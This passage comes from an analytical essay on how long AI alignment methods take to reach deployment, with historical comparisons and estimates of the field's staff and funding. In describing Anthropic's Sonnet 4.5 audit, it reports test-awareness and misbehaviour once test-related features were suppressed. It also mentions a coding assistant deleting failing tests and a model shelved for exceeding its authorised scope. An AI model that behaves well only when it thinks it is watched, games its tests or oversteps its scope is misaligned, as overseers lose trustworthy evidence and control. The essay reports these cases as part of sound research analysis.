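| Public-key cryptography | 5 years (1977, RSA) | 6 years | 33 years (1949, Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy) |
| Median | 19 years | 56 years | 152 years |

The frameworks and their dates are the same in every column, but the median rises from 19 years to 152 as the chosen start dates get earlier. Someone could therefore choose later starts to argue that alignment researchers should already have a paradigm, or earlier ones to defend their slow progress. Alignment's own start date is also open to choice, since it could be 2001 or 2016.

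Secret research complicates cryptography's start date further. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described public-key encryption in a classified report in January 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973. The British government disclosed this work only in 1997. Van Oorschot notes that Ellis's report gave no sign that he saw the method's value for sharing keys, which later became its most important use. Counting from 1970 doubles the formation time to 12 years, but the people who formed the public field mostly had to work out the ideas for themselves.

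Cryptography also had the unusual advantage of building on mature fields. Goldwasser and Micali could take their methods from number theory and the theory of computation, and needed only to apply them to secrecy. Kuhn excludes from his pattern fields such as biochemistry, which arose by combining mature specialties. Alignment might get a framework quickly in the same way if computer science already has the right tools. But borrowing is probably easiest for problems that people can state mathematically, and researchers still disagree about which mathematical statement would capture good behaviour.

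All five fields eventually reached a framework, so their times understate how long young fields take. Kuhn thought it an open question which parts of the social sciences had a paradigm. Wilhelm Wundt opened his psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, and psychologists still work in several schools. If there were one field that never reached a framework for each of the five that did, the median for all ten would be at least 138 years, because only five would have finished by then. Nobody has a full list of the fields that never reached a framework, so the size of the correction is unknown.

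This history fits fairly well with Adam Shimi's claim that fields take decades at best, and centuries at worst, to progress through a series of paradigms. In optics, physicists accepted Newton's particles of light in the eighteenth century, waves in the nineteenth and photons in the twentieth. Cryptography is consistent with his claim too, because in six years cryptographers reached only their first paradigm. But his claim is about how long understanding takes, so it doesn't imply that useful results take as long.

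### Useful results before a framework

Steam engines and vaccines were in use generations before anyone could explain them. Measured from theory to use, the lag is about −138 years for steam engines (from Clausius's theory to Newcomen's engine) and about −76 years for vaccines. A negative lag means that the application didn't have to wait for the theory, so a planner who added time for the field to form would have overestimated the wait by all of that time.

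Diffie and Hellman write that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, appeared in the 1920s and that information theorists gave it a firm theoretical basis about 25 years later.

Sometimes the useful device also helped produce the theory. Carnot was trying to understand engines that already existed. People who believed that electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it and produced the Leyden jar, which then contributed much to Franklin's theory. Their own theory was incomplete and most of their colleagues didn't share it, but it suggested a productive experiment. Kuhn doubts that anyone experimenting at random would have found the jar. He also thinks that crafts such as medicine and metalworking helped many new sciences begin, because craftsmen had collected facts that a casual observer would never notice.

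One success, such as Newcomen's steam engine, is enough to show that practice can succeed without a sound theory. But the five cases are a poor basis for estimating how often it does, since historians remember Newcomen and Jenner because they succeeded. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years because of a mistaken theory, and alchemists spent centuries failing to make gold.

A more serious difficulty for alignment is that engines and vaccines were easy to test. A mine owner could see whether the water was going down. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the weight of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. From 1811, a monthly report published these figures for engines in Cornwall, so that engineers could copy whatever worked best. Average duty more than doubled by the 1840s, before Clausius had published anything on thermodynamics.

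Doctors could also judge smallpox inoculation by counting deaths, without any theory of germs. During Boston's epidemic of 1721, Zabdiel Boylston put infected matter into small cuts in people's skin, which usually gave them a milder case of smallpox. About 2% of them died, compared with about 14% of people who caught the disease in the ordinary way. Healthier people may have been more likely to volunteer, but the difference was large enough to be persuasive.

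Ciphers are much harder to judge by results, because a cipher that has failed looks the same to its users as one that works. The German armed forces relied on Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while Allied codebreakers read many of their messages. Diffie and Hellman write that before the twentieth century, people had eventually broken every cipher anyone proposed. Centuries of practice without a theory gave cryptographers a long series of systems that seemed secure to their users.

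Engineers could still get this wrong after 1982. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting how it rejected them. Shoppers would not have noticed the attack. Theorists had defined security against this kind of attack several years earlier, but the version of RSA that websites used did not meet the definition.

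People could also learn from the failures of early engines. In 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing more than a hundred people. Congress passed a safety law that year and a much stronger one in 1852, after many more explosions. Each explosion destroyed only one boat, so people could inspect the wreckage and build a better boiler. Electrical researchers likewise took more care after Georg Richmann, a physicist in St Petersburg, died in 1753 while trying to measure the electricity in a thunderstorm.

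Developers can use trial and error to fix a coding assistant that deletes failing tests, much as engineers improved the steam engine. Developers who want to know whether a model is hiding something from them are more like the users of Enigma, who didn't know their messages were being read. They also couldn't count on a second attempt if an AI took control for good. The successes of steam and vaccination are therefore weak evidence that developers can solve these problems without theory.

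## What lags has alignment research itself shown?

The five methods below come from different parts of alignment research. Each lag runs from the paper usually credited with the method to the date a developer first documented using it in a released system or in pre-release checks. Three methods had lags ranging from three months to four years and seven months. The other two are more than eight years old and seem to have no documented use of that kind.

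### Learning from human preferences

Training from human feedback usually traces its modern form to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with video games and simulated robots. People compared short video clips instead of written answers, and the second model that learns to predict their choices, called the reward model, gave each clip a score. If the clips score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is:

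e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand.

The paper came out in June 2017. Four years and seven months later, on 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, had become the default in the service that sells its models to other companies. OpenAI called this the first application of its alignment research to its product.

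The end date is debatable. OpenAI had offered an early version of InstructGPT since January 2021, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) says that the earlier versions learned only from answers people had written, not from comparisons. The models that became the default in 2022 also used a slightly different training method from the one in the paper. If the lag is instead measured to the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on human comparisons and released in November 2022, it is five years and five months.

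The start date makes a larger difference. Christiano and colleagues write that other researchers had already considered the basic approach, and that their algorithm follows work from 2012 on much simpler tasks. Counting from 2012 makes the lag about ten years. Mansfield's rule of counting from the last finding a product needed would reduce it to 16 months. Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure from two projects on language models, the later of which trained a model to summarise text and appeared in September 2020.

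The wait was partly because OpenAI had no commercial language model to make more helpful with the 2017 method until June 2020, when it started selling access to GPT-3. InstructGPT became the default 19 months later.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some human judgements with about ten written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. Developers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a reward model.

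The paper appeared in December 2022. Anthropic, where the team worked, released its Claude assistant after a lag of three months, on 14 March 2023. In *Claude's Constitution* (2023), the company confirms that it had trained Claude with the method, using an updated set of principles.

The lag from publication to use may have been even shorter. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), partner companies had been testing Claude for a few months before the release. If those versions already used constitutional AI, the method may have been in use before Anthropic published it. A company that develops a method for its own product can choose when to publish, so this lag is weak evidence of how long the research took.

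Constitutional AI also needed the reward models that earlier researchers had developed. Measuring from the 2017 paper on human preferences would lengthen its lag to five years and nine months. But the method did remove one source of delay, as the team intended. Developers who rely on human judgements have to collect new ones whenever they change what they want from a model. With constitutional AI, they can rewrite a principle and have a model make the comparisons again.

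### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct this activity from a large set of "features", with only a few active at a time. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature and give the feature a label, such as "fictional content".

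*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied sparse autoencoders to language models in September 2023. Anthropic researchers tried them on a tiny one-layer model that October and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. The first clear use in a pre-release audit came two years after the September 2023 paper, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) appeared at the end of September 2025.

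The audit used the features to investigate the awkward finding that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when people were testing it, which Fortune (2025) reported the following week. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model said in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none of them.

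The team then suppressed internal representations that seemed related to tests, fiction and fakery. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from a simpler method that compares the model's activity on contrasting prompts. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so disrupting the model probably wasn't enough to cause it.

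The model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. But in a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, the model never misbehaved, whichever representations the team suppressed. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the representations mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

The lag would shorten to 20 months if sparse autoencoders were used in Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment, which appeared in May 2025 in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, traces them to work on images in 2011, so the lag could also be counted as 14 years.

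Anthropic has since used the features during training as well. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and looked for features associated with concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Researchers were still working out what the features do a few months after the Sonnet 4.5 audit, when *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposed an account based on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

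### Debate and logical induction

*AI safety via debate* (May 2018) introduced debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. No developer seems to have documented using it to train a released model or to decide whether to release one. Some may have done so without publishing it.

Researchers have spent much of the time since then repairing the theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original version assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. If the number of steps doubles whenever a problem grows by one unit, a problem of size 50 takes about a quadrillion steps. They designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps. If that number were the cube of the problem's size, the same problem would take 125,000 steps.

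Another difficulty went more than four years without a proposed solution. In December 2020, researchers described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater knew existed but couldn't find. A method for avoiding this appeared in June 2025. A month earlier, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) had outlined how a developer might use debate to argue that a system was safe.

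Work on debate was still active in 2026, and still largely about whether it works. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) added to the theory in February. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, followed in September. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), from October, concerns the judges. It fixed the facts, evidence and conclusion of a debater's turn and controlled the style separately, which helps distinguish the effect of good evidence from the effect of good presentation. The problem wasn't new, as the 2018 team had already thanked colleagues for conversations about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

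Logical induction is older still. *Logical Induction* appeared in September 2016. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains the logical induction algorithm as a prediction market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if somebody proves it, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The market also has to reflect logical relations between statements. If a proof shows that two statements can't both be true, someone who owns a share in each can count on at most $1 from the pair.

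The 2024 paper calls this work the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic, and theorists still build on it. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and no AI developer appears to have used it in a product or a release decision.

| Line of work | First paper | First documented use | Lag | Other defensible counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022, InstructGPT becomes OpenAI's default | 4 years 7 months | 16 months from the 2020 work on summaries; about 10 years from 2012 |
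| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude | 3 months | Zero or less if the test versions used it; 5 years 9 months from 2017 |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | September 2025, audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 years | 16 months from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet; 14 years from 2011 |
| Debate | May 2018 | None known | Over 8 years so far | |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | None known | Over 10 years so far | |

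### The 18-month estimate

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement the best alignment idea available at any given time, run some basic tests and deploy it. He thought it would probably take less than six months, but gave a longer estimate because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. He argued that if very capable AI is more than 18 months away, researchers should mostly look for better ideas, and whether it is 10 or 100 years away should rarely affect what they work on.

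When a reader asked for his reasoning, Wentworth said that relatively complicated software projects generally take about that long. He added that if a competent team takes longer, it has run into unsolved research problems. He gave no figures from alignment.

The dates of past alignment work give Wentworth some support. It took 16 months to get from summarising text to InstructGPT, and another 16 to get from finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet to using them in an audit. Constitutional AI took three months at most. In all three cases, researchers had already shown that the method worked on a language model, which is roughly where Wentworth's 18 months would begin.

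His estimate doesn't include the time needed to get a method to that point. A competent team's delay couldn't disprove it either, because he would attribute any time beyond the estimate to unsolved research. Researchers working on debate have spent eight years on such problems. A planner could reasonably allow 18 months for a technique that already works on current models, but would have to add an unknown amount of time for one that doesn't.

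Another reader asked whether timelines would matter more if deployment took five years. Wentworth agreed that he would then care about the chance of very capable AI arriving within about five years. The same reader suggested that, if time is short, people should try to shorten the gap itself, and that funders could pay engineers to put the best current idea into commercial models.

### Does the record show that alignment's lag is short?

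The three methods in use have a median lag of two years, far below the 17 years often quoted for medicine, but this figure counts only successes. If we include debate and logical induction, which are not in use, the median rises to four years and seven months, since both have already gone unused for longer than that. Adding two more methods that have gone unused since before 2022 would raise the median further, to a value we can't know yet.

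A fuller list could also include more quick successes. In April 2024, eleven months after the first paper on direct preference optimisation, Meta said it had used the method for Llama 3. The method trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Without a full list of alignment methods, nobody can say how typical these five are. The median is mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on which methods are included.

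Commercial demand also helps explain the short lags. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. However, the training made the model worse at some academic tests. OpenAI worried that methods that worsen performance were less likely to be adopted, and reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. A method that makes a model safer but noticeably slower might take much longer to be adopted.

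Developers have had less commercial reason to use debate, since early chatbot users could often tell for themselves whether an answer was helpful. Some of its eight-year lag may therefore be due to the lack of systems that need it, much as the 2017 method's lag included the time before GPT-3. If so, the lag could end quickly once developers need debate, provided the theoretical problems are solved by then.

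### Use and success

All these lags are measured only up to first use, which is much easier to date than success. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default, it described the models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and warned that models that follow instructions better may also be easier to misuse. OpenAI had trained the models to match the preferences of its contractors and researchers, and nobody had shown that those preferences would be a good guide for a much more capable system.

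Almost five years later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. InstructGPT was meant to do what users intend, which includes staying within scope. Learning from human preferences reached a product in under five years, but after nine years neither it nor the methods developers have added to it can guarantee that a model does what users intend.

Anthropic is similarly cautious about the training that grew out of constitutional AI. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that even if its current methods succeed, "we might fail later as models become more capable". The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders described an ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model won't deceive anyone. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which suppressed ten features, produced useful evidence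 but nothing close to a guarantee.

A change in how developers build AI could also undo earlier success. Daniel Paleka, replying to Wentworth, pointed out that interpretability methods designed for transformers might fail completely on another kind of model. Developers would then need to adapt or replace them, and part of the lag would start again.

Logical induction is the opposite case because it met its researchers' own standard but has not reached a product. Its lag is zero if success means meeting the field's own goals, but has not yet ended if success means use in products.

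### Improving methods in use

Supporters of current methods can reply that the methods don't need to be right the first time, because developers release a model, see what goes wrong and improve the next one. Anthropic arrived at many of Claude's early principles by trial and error. Training sometimes made the model judgemental or annoying, so the company added principles to make its answers less preachy. It also found that long, specific principles tended to work worse than short, general ones. By 2026 it had replaced the list of principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them.

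This reply is good for faults that users or developers can see, as it was for steam engines, but weaker when the model can recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to tests became more prominent during training, and suppressing some of them made it behave worse. A developer who keeps whichever training changes improve test results may partly be teaching the model to spot tests. But the audit also caught this problem, with the help of a method that had only recently come into use.

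Gradual improvement may therefore be enough if capabilities grow slowly enough for serious faults to show up while people can still correct them. The record covers only systems that people could correct, so we can't infer from it whether the same approach would work on a system that could prevent correction.

### Problems supplied by theory

Defenders of mathematical work say that judging it by its products misses much of its value. In their view, foundational researchers had already identified, years earlier, many of the problems that machine-learning researchers now study. They accept that such research is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, but argue that it costs little to fund and that methods that work on the first human-level systems may not work on far more capable ones.

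Wentworth makes a related argument for choosing theoretical problems that hold back many approaches at once, because progress on one should help several kinds of practical research along the way. His work on abstraction began with questions about agents, and he thinks it may also help people build interpretability tools. A commenter, jacob_cannell, was less optimistic about new theory. He noted that the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers began experimenting with aircraft. He argued that if very capable AI is less than ten years away, the theory it depends on mostly exists already, and people starting long theoretical careers now will be too late to influence it.

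The history of learning from human preferences partly supports the defenders. Christiano and colleagues linked their problem to concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in a 2014 book and to later work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also noted that their method could be seen as a case of a 2016 mathematical framework in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to learn. But their algorithm followed earlier machine learning experiments. Theory seems to have helped explain why the problem mattered, but most of the solution seems to have come from practical research.

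If taking up a problem counts as use, the lag from Bostrom's book to the 2017 paper was three years, and the resulting method took almost five more to reach a product. The book's share of the credit is hard to judge, because engineers training robots would eventually have noticed that their scoring rules produced behaviour nobody wanted, and might have developed the same method without the book.

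## How fast are alignment's staff and funding growing?

Most of alignment's record comes from a time when the field was much smaller. In 2022, the year InstructGPT became OpenAI's default model, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time count as one. McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*).

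Technical AI safety is broader than alignment. McAleese's list includes groups that defend AI systems against attackers, forecast AI progress or test models for dangerous abilities. Most of the 500 non-technical people don't do alignment research, so the technical figure is more useful here.

### How reliable is the growth rate?

McAleese listed every relevant organisation he could find, along with its founding date. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and described the final number as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTE between them. He then fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in technical FTE. At that rate:

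doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years

His own totals imply faster growth, since going from 300 to 600 in three years takes about 26% a year.

The curve is probably too flat because he assumed that every organisation had always had its present size. Google DeepMind has 30 FTE on the list, so he also counted 30 for 2010, the year it opened, out of a total of 50 for the whole field. In his 2022 model, he had instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. He gave the growth rate from that model as 28% in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

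One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what they would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. A starting figure of 30 or fewer would mean average growth of at least 35% a year since 2015.

The same assumption affects recent years. The organisations on the list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTE at their 2025 sizes. Growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year, but this leaves out any hiring by those organisations since 2022, and McAleese says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been growing rapidly. The 26% figure overstates growth, because he used a shorter list in 2022 and part of the apparent doubling comes from organisations he hadn't included.

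| Comparison | Technical FTE | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, with 2022 reconstructed from it | 386 to 604 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | | 21% | 3.6 years |
| 2022 estimate against 2025 estimate | 300 to 600 | 26% | 3 years |
| Commenter's guess for 2015 against 2025 list | At most 30 to 604 | At least 35% | At most 2.3 years |

Recent growth of 20 to 30% a year seems a reasonable reading of this, though nobody has measured it well.

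The size of the field is less certain than its growth. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These figures surprised some readers, one of whom thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from their publications. He accepted that he might have underestimated these teams, and that including staff who work on safety only some of the time could add a lot to the total.

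A broader definition gives very different numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to a summary of the column, OpenAI has around 200 safety staff, more than 13 times McAleese's figure, but "safety" can cover jobs as different as alignment research, policy and policing users. The number of alignment researchers at OpenAI could therefore be anywhere between the two figures.

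Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that he might still be undercounting by 50 to 100%. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025. McAleese replied that the change in his assumptions explained some of the revision. If he missed the same proportion of the field every year, the growth rate would be unaffected.

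The non-technical count is less reliable. Going from 100 to 500 FTE in three years would take growth of 71% a year, but McAleese puts the rate at about 30%. He also found that linear growth fitted the data well, which would mean that the percentage rate falls each year. Some of the 500 also work mainly on other things. He counted 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them would be relevant to risks from transformative AI.

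McAleese doesn't appear to have published a count for 2026. Extending his curve by a year gives about 730 technical FTE in September 2026, assuming the trend continued.

### Who is joining?

Many newcomers enter through fellowships, temporary programmes in which they do research under a mentor. An April 2026 review of AI safety hiring forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. That is more than three times the number of technical FTE McAleese had counted in the whole field.

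The fellows can't all be getting jobs at the organisations on McAleese's list. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of all fellows did the same, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, but growth of 20 to 30% from 604 would add only 120 to 180. Either most fellows leave the field, or many go to universities and companies whose staff McAleese didn't count. Some may also complete more than one fellowship. The review's author doubts that the 80% figure applies to every programme, especially the short or remote ones.

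Most of these fellows are early in their careers and need supervision, and there are too few senior researchers to provide it. Hiring managers interviewed by a MATS employee said the shortage made them extremely selective, because they needed recruits who could contribute without much help. The review's author also found that research managers were especially hard to hire. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so some people now aiming for research jobs might be more useful managing others.

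Because of this shortage, the number of fellows is a poor guide to how many new projects the field can start. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. An organisation with one experienced researcher and ten recent fellows has the same 11 FTE as one with 11 experienced researchers, but it probably can't run as many independent projects.

The field also has too few grantmakers. The review put the number working on AI safety at just a few dozen worldwide. They are often fairly junior, so more money doesn't automatically mean good proposals get funded quickly.

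### How much of the work is foundational?

McAleese put each organisation in a single category. Adding up the active technical FTE by category gives the following:

| Category | FTE in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Agent foundations and theoretical research | 12 | 2% |
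| Everything else, including security, AI control and reinforcement learning | 98 | 16% |

Only 12 of the 604 FTE are in the two categories devoted to theory. Eight work in agent foundations, including five at Dovetail, and the other four are at the Alignment Research Center. Most of the remaining 592 experiment on AI systems or test them.

The categories are crude because each organisation's whole staff is counted in just one. All 40 of Anthropic's FTE count as interpretability, for example, and all 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) count as evaluations, even though AISI had an alignment team that worked on theory. Timaeus and Simplex, which McAleese lists under interpretability, also do theoretical work. Counting both as theory would raise that category to 22 FTE, still less than 4% of the field.

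Foundational work also seems to have shrunk while the field as a whole grew. McAleese lists 22 FTE in theory and agent foundations in 2023, ten of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical research he records as ending in 2024. His non-technical list includes the institute with five FTE doing advocacy. An average growth rate for technical safety is therefore a poor guide to agent foundations, the subfield that best fits the preparadigmatic label.

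This may now be changing. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, combines theory with experiments and hopes to use AI to automate much of its research. It aims to reach 40 to 80 FTE within two years. Even 40 would be more than three times the 12 FTE on McAleese's list, though Resolution's staff will include engineers and experimentalists as well as theorists. Resolution says no large organisation in alignment had previously focused on theory.

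Some of these people will be changing employers rather than entering the field. Resolution's founding team came from AISI and Timaeus, both of which McAleese already counted. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting from the same small group as everyone else. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it won't directly help the thousands of recent fellows gain experience.

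### How much money is going to alignment?

The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, funds research in universities and other organisations. It had over £27 million available by 20 February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Divided equally among them, £27 million would be about £450,000 per project. A second round was planned for summer 2026.

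The project's backers include governments, charities and several AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists that amount as $7.5 million, and at the same exchange rate the whole fund is about $36 million.

A single grant has since far exceeded that. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

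Funding could grow much faster than staff, because Resolution wants to spend heavily on computing. Before it received the grant, it planned to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if it could show that automated research worked. It expected most of its impact to come from automation, which requires a lot of paid use of AI models.

Coefficient Giving has also given a grant to Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the grant at $36 million, about as much as the whole Alignment Project had in February.

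Berger expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value them. If their shares fell sharply, safety groups could lose funding even if the systems they study had become no safer.

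The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has by far the largest sums, but it is hard to tell how much will go to alignment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), so alignment can have received very little.

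The foundation has since greatly increased its giving. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). These commitments cover all its programmes, several of which are unrelated to alignment.

The OpenAI Foundation's most relevant programme is AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants from this programme for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba doesn't say how much each area will receive. Some of the model safety money won't go to alignment research, because the foundation also funds independent testing and industry standards under that heading. The foundation's larger promise of $25 billion covers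 both AI resilience and curing diseases, and has no closing date.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose | Share for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory and experiments | Nearly all |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | 60 research projects in the first round | All |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36 million | AI control and related safety research | Depends on whether control counts |
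| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, life sciences | $100 million | Disease research | None |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $100 million over two rounds | Community organisations | None |

The second People-First round, announced in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), went to 163 organisations doing work such as local journalism and helping people find housing.

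We can't add up the figures in the table to get alignment's yearly budget, because the grants cover different periods, some of them unstated, and the table omits AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams. The Resolution grant is good evidence that philanthropic funding rose sharply in 2026, but we would need comparable totals for at least two years to calculate a growth rate.

### Is alignment keeping up with capabilities research?

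The staff of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, may be growing faster than alignment's. One commenter compared McAleese's growth curve with a chart of capabilities researchers and inferred that their number was rising by 30 to 40% a year. This is weak evidence because it is a reading of somebody else's chart, which may be based on a different definition of a researcher.

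How fast the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls depends heavily on which growth rates are right. If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio halves in a little over six years. If they grow by 30% and 26%, halving takes about 22 years. Nobody seems to have counted both groups in the same way, and the uncertainty in McAleese's figures alone could account for most of the difference between these two scenarios.

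The funding gap is much clearer. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report by *The Economist* that 29 new AI research companies had raised $23 billion in two years. Resolution's grant is about 0.7% of that, and the $23 billion excludes established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some of these companies would object to being counted on the capabilities side. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised a reported $8 billion, 50 times Resolution's grant. It says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and that it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead. If all of that money counted as alignment funding, it would far exceed every grant in the table. But the company also intends to build the kind of system that alignment researchers are worried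 about, and it hasn't published a split between alignment and capabilities work.

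## Does adding researchers shorten the lag?

Extra researchers save the most time on parallel work, which people can divide up and do at the same time. For example, a hundred people can check a thousand of a model's answers by taking ten each. Serial work has steps that must follow one another, so it takes a minimum amount of time however many people a field employs. For example, nobody can prove a theorem about deception until somebody has defined deception.

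Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among researchers working in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years. The other 100 consist of four parts that four people can work on at the same time, but each part takes 25 years and can't be finished sooner.

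If every researcher is fully productive, the total time depends on staff numbers like this:

| Researchers | Years to finish everything |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 80 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 25 |

Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 halves the wait, but doubling it again saves no more time, because a team of 80 finishes the parallel work after 15 years and then has to wait another ten years for the serial parts.

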